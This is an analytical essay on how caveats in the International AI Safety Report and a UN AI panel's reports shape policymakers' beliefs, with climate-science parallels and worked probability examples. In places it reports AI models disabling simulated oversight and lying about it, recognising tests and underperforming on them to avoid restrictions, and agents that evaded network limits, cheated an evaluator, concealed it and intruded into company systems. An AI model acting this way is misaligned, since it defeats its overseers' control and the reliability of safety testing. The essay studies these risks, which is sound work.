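# Caveats in consensus reports on AI risk and how decision-makers read them

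## The reports and the complaint about their caveats

The *International AI Safety Report* is a recurring assessment of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. General-purpose AI means AI models and systems, such as the chatbots and coding agents now in everyday use, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, started the series to give policymakers a shared account of the science. Each edition is a consensus report, in which many experts state what they can jointly support and where they disagree.

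The second edition came out in February 2026. In the executive summary, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give three sentences to loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They begin the middle sentence with "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks", then add that these systems "are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation".

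A minister could read that sentence in two ways. One minister learns that more than a hundred experts examined this danger and judged today's systems incapable of it, and so ranks it below scams and deepfakes, which the same summary describes as happening now. Another learns that a catastrophe would require capabilities today's systems lack, and that AI is gaining those capabilities. Both readings fit the sentence. The ministers agree about the systems of 2025 but disagree about those of 2028, because the sentence gives the direction of progress but not how fast it will be.

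The chapter on loss of control, about sixty pages later, contains evidence that both of them could use. Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control requires three things together: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The sentence in the summary covers only capabilities. The chapter's evidence for it is that agents (AI systems that act with limited human oversight) consistently fail on longer tasks and lose track of their progress. Models also could not reliably complete key steps towards copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks that guard access to cloud computing. When models showed worrying behaviour in laboratories, they typically failed in basic ways or their overseers caught them.

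The second minister would find other passages. The length of task that agents can handle on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use. This matters for the reassuring sentence because researchers rely partly on tests to establish what a system cannot do. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the last of their three sentences in the summary, warning that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

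### Who writes the reports, and for whom

The Bletchley series began with an interim report in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Two shorter Key Updates in autumn 2025 covered developments between the annual editions, and the second edition was ready for the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of a panel that advises on the content. The writers have full discretion over the text, though a review process shapes its wording.

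The second edition (2026) has a narrower scope than the first (2025), which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues explain that they chose these risks because scientific understanding of them is weakest. Claims based on limited evidence need many caveats, so the number of hedges in the second edition is partly a result of its subject, and readers should not take it as a sign of timidity.

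The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established by resolution in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. According to an agency report that SpaceDaily carried from the Indian summit, the panel aims to be for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is for global warming. Its first report, a preliminary one of July 2026, set out a "broad consensus" of its members without expecting any of them to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel timed it for a meeting of governments in Geneva that month, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The second Dialogue is in New York in May 2027, and the panel's next annual report is due for it, according to the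 web page for the *Preliminary Report*.

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI added a thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about a single incident. Between May and July of that year, AI agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. On the brief's web page, the panel calls the incident one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of a possible route to losing control, but gives no probability or date for a severe case.

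The two bodies define "loss of control" slightly differently. Bengio and colleagues say control is lost when people have no clear path to getting it back or, in the chapter's wording, when getting it back would be extremely costly or impossible. Under the UN brief's definition, it is enough that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An episode that people eventually end could meet the UN definition but not the other, so a reader who carries a finding from one document to the other may change its meaning without noticing.

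The Bletchley reports make no specific policy recommendations, and the UN panel describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Because their authors may not write "governments should act now", they can convey urgency only through how they word their findings, including the caveats, and they leave readers to decide what to do about those findings.

The Singapore Consensus, by contrast, ranks problems for researchers to work on. It came out of two scientific meetings that Singapore hosted in April 2025 and May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call it a complement to the *International AI Safety Report* and "not a policy document". It is still relevant to the February sentence because the 2026 version's contributors, more than 100 people from 13 countries, describe the ability of AI systems to undermine control as "now a major challenge to safety testing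 in practice" and as an early warning of loss-of-control scenarios.

### Findings, caveats and dates

A finding about current systems, such as "Current systems lack the capabilities," is a claim about the AI systems that existed when researchers gathered the evidence. Systems built later cannot make it false, though they can make it useless.

Every such finding has an evidence cut-off, the date after which no new evidence was added. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues used work published before December 2025, about two months before the report appeared. The systems behind a particular result can be much older. One chart in the chapter on loss of control shows how Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did on tasks relevant to copying themselves, but the report's list of language systems includes their successors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. "Current" therefore covers evidence of several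 ages, and someone who opens the report in the autumn of 2026 also has to allow for the months since December.

How much those months matter depends on the speed of progress, which the sentence leaves out. Bengio and colleagues write that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If that length doubled every seven months, it would reach an eight-hour working day in 28 months. The UN panel's preliminary report gives a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks, and at four months, the same growth would take 16 months. These calculations are not forecasts, because long programming tasks are only one ingredient of loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress slows or stops before 2030, but also that it accelerates dramatically.

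A caveat, or hedge, is any qualification that limits a finding by date, strength of evidence, likelihood or agreement. "Current" limits by date, "in laboratory settings" by strength of evidence, "plausible" by likelihood, and "experts disagree" by agreement. In the February sentence, it is harder to tell which part is the caveat. The first minister takes the lack of capabilities as the finding and the clause about improvement as the caveat, while the second takes the improvement as the finding and the present lack of capabilities as a caveat about timing. In English, the emphasis tends to fall on whatever follows "but", which favours the second minister's reading unless someone quotes only the part before the comma.

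### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies say their work is meant to help with what they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN panel mentions only the risk of waiting in the executive summary of its preliminary report. It writes that decision-makers need evidence, but that by the time it exists "it might be too late".

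The meaning of a caveat such as "current systems lack the capabilities" depends on the version of the dilemma. In the two-sided version, it is a real argument for patience, to be weighed against the danger of delay. In the UN version, it mostly means that the evidence has not caught up yet. Whether governments ought to act early is a separate argument. But a reader unfamiliar with the dilemma may not see that there is anything to weigh, and may treat "not yet shown" as a reason to stop considering the risk.

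### The complaint and its opposite

The complaint about the caveats concerns readers who have little background in AI and many other files on their desks. They cannot supply what the reports leave out, which is how fast AI is changing. If they read that a danger does not exist today, that experts disagree about it and that its likelihood is uncertain, they reasonably conclude that it can wait. Each caveat is honest, but together they give these readers a confidence about future systems that the authors never expressed and may not share. The effect grows as the authors take more care to claim only what they can prove. The readers at risk of being misled are the ones the reports are meant to serve, since specialists already know how fast the systems are changing.

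The UN panel seems to have expected this misreading. In the press release for its brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that the brief neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. The panel would have had little reason to add the second point unless it worried that some readers would mistake uncertainty for such evidence, but this does not show that any official has done so.

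Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, criticised the January 2025 edition for its framing rather than its hedging. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that the report treats safety as a technical property of models, when it depends on whole systems, including the people and organisations around them. Dobbe comes closer to the complaint about caveats when he discusses a heavily qualified finding, that the best available safeguards often have highly significant limitations and lack the quantitative guarantees of other safety-critical fields. He wrote that this finding "should alarm policy makers", which shows that an expert can find cause for alarm in a measured sentence. He also noted that the report's remarks on system-wide approaches to safety were left out of the executive summary.

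The opposite complaint is that these reports give speculative risks too much weight. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make this complaint about the UN brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They quote the panel's statement that some experts find human extinction plausible, others think it highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. They call this a "presumed neutral position" and argue that it serves to justify concern about the models, when the companies' liability for their own conduct would be reason enough to act. They also object that the panel ignored its own caveat. The panel wrote that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are only shorthand for observable behaviour, but later wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group. The objection about wording is easier to check, and the quotations support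 it. The objection about extinction is harder to assess because Tucker and colleagues offer no evidence that the probability is low. They dispute whether the argument should rely at all on an outcome whose probability nobody can estimate.

So the sentence "no reliable estimate is available" draws criticism from two sides. Some readers assume the missing number is near zero and are reassured, while others assume it is large and are frightened. Ressa described something similar on the day the brief came out. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, she says that people have long talked about AI risk as if either everything is going to die or "it doesn't really matter". At the same event, Bengio asked for a distinction between what scientists know and what they can only extrapolate from it, which he said experts still disagree about.

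### What it means to mislead

A caveat misleads when a reader forms a belief about future systems that the report's evidence does not support, even if every sentence in the report is accurate. If the first minister decides that loss of control is impossible before 2030, the February evidence does not support that belief, because the authors leave open a dramatic acceleration before then. The second minister would also be misled if they decided that scientists expect loss of control within a few years, because Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence is insufficient to determine whether and how today's capabilities would grow into such a risk.

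The definition covers beliefs, not decisions. A minister who understands the evidence but prefers to wait because early rules have drawbacks may be making a bad decision, but no caveat has misled them. A reader can also be wrong without being misled. Someone who believed in February 2026 what the evidence up to November 2025 supported, and was then surprised by events that summer, had read the report correctly but was relying on old evidence.

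## How expert review shapes the wording

Hundreds of people read drafts of the report's second edition before any minister saw it. Each of them could object to the wording, and a confident claim about 2028 draws more objections than a careful one about 2025. Some of the report's caution comes from this review and would be there even if every writer were privately alarmed.

### From the writing team to the Chair

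A team of more than 30 people, including two lead writers and three chapter leads, drafted the text. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside specialists commented on early drafts of each subject. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of Senior Advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers considered the comments and adopted them "where appropriate". Bengio, as Chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text.

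Suppose a first draft read: "Current systems cannot escape human control, but systems built in the next few years may." A specialist in testing asks how anyone knows they "cannot", since the tests covered only certain tasks, and the writers change it to "lack the capabilities". A Senior Adviser asks what evidence supports "the next few years". Another would accept the phrase but wants a probability, which nobody can supply. The writers settle on "are improving in relevant areas", which all of them can accept. This invented example shows how a sentence can keep its claim about the present but lose its claim about the future without anyone trying to play down the danger.

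The reviewers were a varied group. The Senior Advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, whose public views on the dangers of AI differ widely. About 30 civil society organisations took part, as did 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Roel Dobbe, who had criticised the framing of the first edition, informally reviewed the second. The advisory panel "provided technical feedback only", so a government's nominee could dispute a figure but had no formal power to block a politically awkward sentence.

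Two of the report's writers, Stephen Clare and Stephen Casper, described the process a week after publication, in The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026). Casper said that the organisers had deliberately left the writers free to reject comments from industry and government. He said the writers had to act on comments from some of the report's chairs, members and advisers, though he was vague about which. He recalled that "one very prominent AI organization" disliked a paragraph and failed to get it changed. Clare added that the writers' contracts were with Mila, and that the secretariat in the AI Security Institute was responsible only for delivering the report.

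The anecdote is good evidence that companies had no veto. But Casper did not name the organisation or describe the paragraph, so it is unclear whether the company wanted a softer text or a more alarming one. The anecdote also provides little evidence about the comments that succeeded, because a writer who accepts a reviewer's extra "may" has little reason to mention it on a podcast.

### The UN panel and the IPCC

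The stated procedure of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is simpler. Its 40 members wrote the July report, and the panel states that they had "full discretion" over the content of the report, which does not represent the views of the United Nations or of any government.

Three of the 40 also worked on the Bletchley series' second edition: Bengio as Chair, and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as Senior Advisers. A minister should therefore give agreement between the two bodies less weight than agreement between two independent opinions.

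Governments have much more say in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988. They nominate authors, comment on drafts, and finally send delegations to approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Officials from 113 governments did this for the 2007 volume on the physical science. The procedure makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, but it also lets any delegation contest any word.

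According to Rishi Bommasani's *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), IPCC scientists reach agreement through repeated discussion instead of voting. Where they cannot agree, they use standard terms tied to a scale of likelihood. Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who is also listed among the writers of the second *International AI Safety Report*, argued that AI had no equivalent. In his view, the first report gathered evidence and reported whatever consensus already existed, but nobody had a process for forming a new one. If he is right, there may be no agreed statement about future systems partly because experts have had no occasion to try to reach one.

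### Why the wording leans towards caution

Four pressures favour cautious wording even when nobody can overrule the writers. One is that people with opposed views must be able to accept the same sentences. Someone who expects loss of control within five years and someone who never expects it can both agree that current systems lack the capabilities for it, but they can only agree on a sentence about 2028 if it is loose enough to rule nothing out. Bengio and colleagues, for example, write that progress before 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. Reports therefore contain firm sentences about the present next to vague ones about the future, and a reader in a hurry will remember the firm ones.

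The AI reports are under less of this pressure than the IPCC. According to the disclaimer, the second edition does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, of any individual writer or adviser, or of the governments that supported it. Nobody has to endorse every sentence, but the writers still want a text that the whole group can accept.

The writers also need something to cite. Bommasani notes that the AI report does not require its sources to be peer-reviewed. Its writers judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it sets out its methods, earlier work, limitations and opposing views. This lets them use recent work that a peer-review requirement would exclude, but the work still has to be published. Companies have incentives to keep important information to themselves, so a reviewer at a company may know how an unreleased model performs when the writers have no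 source they can cite for it.

The evidence cut-off adds to the effect. As long as AI capabilities mostly rise, results that miss the deadline will show stronger systems more often than weaker ones, so the report will tend to understate capabilities by the time anyone reads it. The same delay can make it too gloomy about safeguards, which also improve.

The last pressure is reputation. An expert who warns of a disaster that does not happen may lose more credibility than one who understates a danger. Most of the evidence for this comes from climate science.

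### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". In their account, these scientists are more afraid of overpredicting than of underpredicting. A simple fear of being wrong would not produce the tendency, they argue, because estimates can be wrong in either direction. They see a similar preference in statistics, where the usual 95% threshold guards more strictly against finding an effect that is not there than against missing a real one.

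Part of their evidence came from earlier studies that compared IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than the models had simulated. Temperatures stayed in the upper part of the projected range. The IPCC's judgement on hurricanes was close to that of a later group of ten experts with a wide range of views. The clearest exception was the IPCC's first report, of 1990, which projected more warming and sea-level rise than occurred.

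The rest came from interviews that two of the four authors held between 2008 and 2011 with scientists who studied the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. Several ozone researchers had later worked on climate assessments, and they remembered a NASA press release from February 1992, which warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. The chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. A newspaper editorial accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said there would be no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for too little drama.

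Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's reports. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who had contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each report had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He said this was partly because industry had "absolutely vilified" Ben Santer, the lead author of the 1995 report's chapter attributing global warming to human activity.

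The comparisons are better evidence that some projections were too low than of why they were. They cover a few quantities over short periods, and some of the studies used overlapping data, so they are not independent confirmations. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that predictions may lag because of how the climate itself responds, even if scientific culture plays no part. The interviews offer some evidence about motive, but they are recollections by people who already thought the reports were too mild, and Harris describes fear of outside attack as much as any scientific norm. "Least drama" is a plausible hypothesis with some support, and Brysse and colleagues present it as a hypothesis.

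### The sea-level range of 2007

They examine a range of sea-level projections most closely. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) projected that average sea level in the 2090s would be 18 to 59 centimetres higher than in 1980–1999. The range ran from the low end of the projection for the lowest-emission scenario to the high end of the projection for the highest.

In RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, Stefan Rahmstorf broke down the sea level rise projected under the highest scenario. Rahmstorf, a climate scientist, was in the German delegation at the approval meeting in Paris. The central estimate was about 40 centimetres. The expansion of seawater as it warms contributed 28 centimetres, and melting glaciers outside Greenland and Antarctica added 12. Changes in snowfall and surface melting on the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets subtracted 3, because the models projected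 that Antarctica would gain snow. Faster ice flow into the sea added the remaining 3.

The authors were least sure of that last figure. Satellites and field measurements had recently shown glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica speeding up, and no model could reproduce it. So they took an estimate of the extra ice loss between 1993 and 2003, about a third of a millimetre of sea level a year, and assumed it would continue unchanged for the rest of the century. In the underlying chapter, they also worked out two alternatives. If the acceleration was temporary, the projected rise would be 2 centimetres smaller. If it grew in step with global temperature, the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher. They stressed that they could not assess how likely any of the three was.

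The table covered only the assumption of no change in ice flow, although the authors had no grounds for thinking it the most likely. They headed the numbers "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow" and warned in the text below that larger values could not be excluded. Even so, RealClimate found that many articles had presented the range as good news, with some reporting that the IPCC had cut its upper limit from 88 centimetres to 59. The older figure included an allowance for uncertainty about ice that the new one left out. The 2001 report would have given similar ranges if it had treated the uncertainties in the same way.

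According to Brysse and colleagues, the authors could instead have used the existing ice-sheet models and explained their faults, set out several rough estimates side by side and discussed how far to trust each one, or kept the numbers and called them a probable lower bound. Several authors told the interviewers that their choice was the best judgement possible on the information they had.

Governments had to approve every line, but in Rahmstorf's account of the meeting, one of them wanted a plainer warning and the scientists' draft stood. The German delegation proposed taking the ice-flow estimate out of the table, which would have made the numbers slightly smaller but clarified what they covered. The proposal found no support, and one reason the authors gave was that they could not recalculate the figures quickly. Rahmstorf and his colleagues also tried "in vain" to have the summary mention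 that the models had underestimated past sea-level rise, giving 1.2 millimetres a year for 1961–2003 when the measured rate was 1.8. The writers of both AI reports do not need government approval, but that freedom would not have prevented this problem.

In *The Limits of Consensus*, published in *Science*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) blamed the search for agreement for directing attention to expected outcomes, which then become anchored as numbers in policymakers' minds. They argued that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than further consensus. In extracts printed by the environmental magazine Grist, they complain that caveats are "often cryptic or lost entirely" in the summaries. The 2001 summary had given a figure for what West Antarctica might contribute after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention that ice sheet by name. They recommended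 asking experts directly for their estimates where models fail, and suggested short special reports by small groups, perhaps by competing teams. The UN panel's thematic briefs are similarly short and focused, though one body writes them all.

The article drew a reply in the letters pages. According to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), the reply charged that Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues had made "several misleading statements", including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. Oppenheimer later wrote the "least drama" paper with three others, so the article and that paper are not independent critiques.

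Nobody can yet say whether 59 centimetres was too low, because the range concerns the 2090s. But concern for reputation is hardly needed to explain why the effect of ice flow was left out. The summary's stated reason is that "a basis in published literature is lacking". New methods for estimating ice flow missed the deadline, although the writing team had seen some of the results, and the experts disagreed about how large the effect might be. The team left out what it could not quantify, whether it was reassuring or worrying. Because the reassuring alternative amounted to 2 centimetres and the worrying one to as much as 20, this seemingly neutral rule made the range too reassuring, even if nobody feared a headline.

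For AI, the equivalent of ice flow is the speed of future progress. It is hard to quantify and experts disagree about it, so reports tend to leave it out of their firm statements. Whether this makes a report too reassuring depends on what else is missing. Better safeguards and unexpected obstacles to progress are also hard to quantify, and leaving them out overstates the risk.

### Errors in the other direction

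The Asia chapter in the same 2007 assessment's volume on climate impacts contained a well-known exaggeration. It put the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 at "very high" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. In January 2010 the IPCC acknowledged that the estimate was poorly substantiated. It had come from an environmental organisation's report, not from peer-reviewed research, and had stayed in the text through the IPCC's rounds of review. That year the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair commissioned an independent review of the IPCC's procedures.

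This weakens the idea that a cautious culture protects assessments from alarming mistakes, though it does not refute Brysse and colleagues, who claimed only a tendency and whose comparisons mostly concern the volumes on physical science. It also complicates complaints about the preference for published evidence, because stricter insistence on peer-reviewed sources might have kept the glacier claim out, even if a looser rule might have let in better estimates of ice flow. Because the AI report relies on its authors' judgement, it can include new warnings sooner, but bad estimates can also get in more easily.

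### Whether AI reports share the bias

The claim that AI reports are biased toward caution rests, so far, on an analogy with climate reports. Casper's account and Bommasani's paper describe how experts produce and weigh the text, but neither measures whether it errs high or low. The climate comparisons required numerical projections and years of observations to check them against. The AI series began only in 2024, and many of its most important sentences are findings about current systems, so later events cannot show that they were too low.

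The analogy also may not fully apply to AI. The reputational part of the "least drama" argument depends on critics punishing false alarms much more than understatements, as the ozone researchers remembered from 1992. AI experts already face complaints about both. An expert who expects criticism from either side may still hedge, but has less reason to understate the risk.

Errors in the report's predictions may become easier to measure. For the second edition, Bengio and colleagues added capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, and four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The scenarios will be hard to mark right or wrong because they range from stagnation to faster progress and cover most of what could happen. Forecasts with dates and numbers can be checked, and if enough of them miss in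 the same direction, readers will be able to see whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate capabilities.

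## What five common caveats say and leave open

Much of the caution in the AI reports is expressed in five kinds of statement: current systems cannot do something, studies found no evidence or no significant difference, testers could not rule something out, experts disagree, and progress could go several ways. Each can suggest conclusions about future systems that do not follow from it. Only experiments can show whether busy readers draw those conclusions, but logic and some arithmetic are enough to show which ones would be mistaken.

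### "Current systems cannot"

Bengio and colleagues head one passage in their chapter on loss of control "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible". The claim concerns the AI agents of late 2025, and it would be true whether they fell short by a tenth or a thousandfold. To conclude anything about the next model, a reader needs to know how far present systems fall short and how quickly AI is improving.

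The apparent size of the gap depends on how often a system has to succeed. The best systems of 2025 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person just over two hours, but they succeeded four times in five only on tasks of about 25 minutes. Whether an agent "can" do a two-hour task therefore depends on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues apply a strict standard when they write that models "cannot reliably complete key steps required for self-replication".

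Reliability matters to a company that wants to automate its accounts, but it matters less when failed attempts have few consequences and one success is enough. If an attempt succeeds one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody steps in after the early failures, which are strong assumptions for an AI system under supervision. Still, a minister who remembers "cannot reliably" as "cannot" will overlook the possibility that the system sometimes succeeds.

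"Current" is also less clear than it looks, because what a model can do depends partly on how people use it. Models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work step by step. Reasoning systems do better when they can use more computing power on an answer, even if nobody changes the model. Outside testers have reportedly added software around some models and found more hacking ability than pre-release tests had shown. A system already in use can therefore gain an ability that a report correctly described it as lacking. The strongest existing systems may also be unreleased ones that the evidence does not cover. Because results depend so much on the prompt and the examples, Bengio and colleagues consider it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a particular dangerous task.

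None of this shows that AI will gain an ability it now lacks. The "yet" in "not yet feasible" may suggest that it will, but reading the word as a forecast is a mistake, the opposite of reading "cannot" as "never will". Bengio and colleagues write that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge, and that they disagree about how unpredictable sudden jumps in capability are.

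### "No evidence" and "no significant difference"

On jobs, Bengio and colleagues write that "early evidence shows no effect on overall employment". On biological weapons, they report that earlier studies of AI assistance found no effect, or small effects that were generally not statistically significant. How much these findings should reassure a minister depends on whether the researchers would have detected an effect if there had been one.

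Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous in some specific way. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous and 700 safe. A weak test that catches one dangerous model in five, and never raises a false alarm, would pass 240 dangerous models and all 700 safe ones. Of the 940 models that pass, 26% would be dangerous. A strong test that catches nine in ten, also with no false alarms, would pass only 30 dangerous models, so 4% of the 730 that pass would be dangerous.

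The general rule needs two quantities. Let p be the probability of danger before the test, which statisticians call the prior, and let d be the chance that the test would reveal a real danger. The probability that a model is dangerous and still passes is p(1 − d). The probability that it is safe, and therefore passes, is 1 − p. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the probability of danger after a clean result:

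P(risk | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

"We found no evidence of danger" is true after both the weak test and the strong one, but the strong test should change the minister's mind and the weak one should barely affect it. If nobody tested at all, d is zero and the formula returns p, yet "there is no evidence of danger" is still true. This is a practical problem for chemical weapons, because researchers have given less attention to evaluating chemical risk than biological risk.

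The final estimate also depends on the starting point. A second minister who began at 5% and saw only the weak test would also end at 4%. The two ministers would then agree, even though only the first had good evidence and the second had barely changed a prior belief. A reader can't work out p or d from the phrase "no evidence".

There is reason to think d is falling for tests of AI models. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their release. Suppose half of the dangerous models that the strong test would have caught now recognise the test and behave well during it. Then d falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the same clean result leaves a 19% chance of danger instead of 4%. The one-half figure is only an illustration, because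 the experiments show that models can behave this way but not how often they do so in ordinary testing.

Tests can also make a system look more capable than it is. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of test results to predict real-world usefulness or risk, and note that tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. False alarms change the meaning of "evidence" of danger much more than the meaning of "no evidence". Suppose the weak test in the example also flags a tenth of the safe models. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous rises only from 26% to 28%, but 70 of the 130 models that the test flags are safe.

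For employment, d is also low, but the reason is that total employment is a poor measure of harm to a small group. If a group that makes up 5% of workers lost a tenth of its jobs, total employment would fall by half a percent, which ordinary fluctuations could hide. Several studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Bengio and colleagues mention the weaker demand for early-career workers in the same sentence as the finding of no overall effect, so readers are unlikely to miss it.

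### A trial with 153 novices

A null result can be hard to interpret even when the study is careful. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that has medical uses but could also be misused. They wanted to measure uplift, or how much an AI system improves a person's success at a task compared with other available tools. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a set of tasks. The researchers randomly gave each person access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI.

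The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Hong and colleagues report no significant difference, meaning chance could easily produce a gap of this size. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

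Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group. With so few, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. This chance is called the study's power, and it is d in the formula. A reader who was 30% confident that AI doubled the odds would still be about 22% confident after reading "no significant difference". The power to detect a tripling was 73%, so 30% confidence in a tripling would fall to about 10%. The actual counts are slightly more reassuring than the phrase, because the AI group had a slightly lower completion rate than the internet group.

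A second analysis suggests that AI may have helped. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at 86%. They also broke the tasks down into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker support than the same result from the planned analysis would have been, because researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results have more freedom to find a pattern.

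The trial thus supports both "AI made no significant difference" and "AI probably helped a little", although the two sound opposed. It does not establish that the models were safe. The intervals include a considerable effect, and the AI group probably didn't get the most out of the models, since 40% of them never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them will change.

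The trial does not establish danger either. Both intervals include no effect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. They also had a fully equipped laboratory, which someone with bad intentions would first have to obtain, and they practised separate steps without combining them into a complete project. The most useful result is a rough upper limit on the models' effect. On average, mid-2025 models probably did not multiply the success of beginners like these on a typical task by more than about 2.6.

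Bengio and colleagues described the wider evidence on uplift as mixed. They cited a study published by Anthropic in which models without safeguards gave substantially more help than the internet alone with stand-in tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. They were still awaiting results from a study part-funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium. That study was probably this trial, which the Forum helped to fund and which appeared about two weeks after their report.

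### "Could not rule out"

In the trial, the AI group could use Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI had released these models with additional safeguards. Bengio and colleagues explain that several companies took this step in 2025 because tests before release "could not rule out the possibility" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The companies' positions differed. Anthropic had found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the capability level at which its policy requires stronger protection, but could not rule out that further testing would find some. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence, but treated GPT-5's reasoning version and ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in this field as a "precautionary approach". Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, by contrast, triggered an early-warning alert for chemical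 and biological risk. A minister who reads only that companies "could not rule out" the danger will not learn of these differences.

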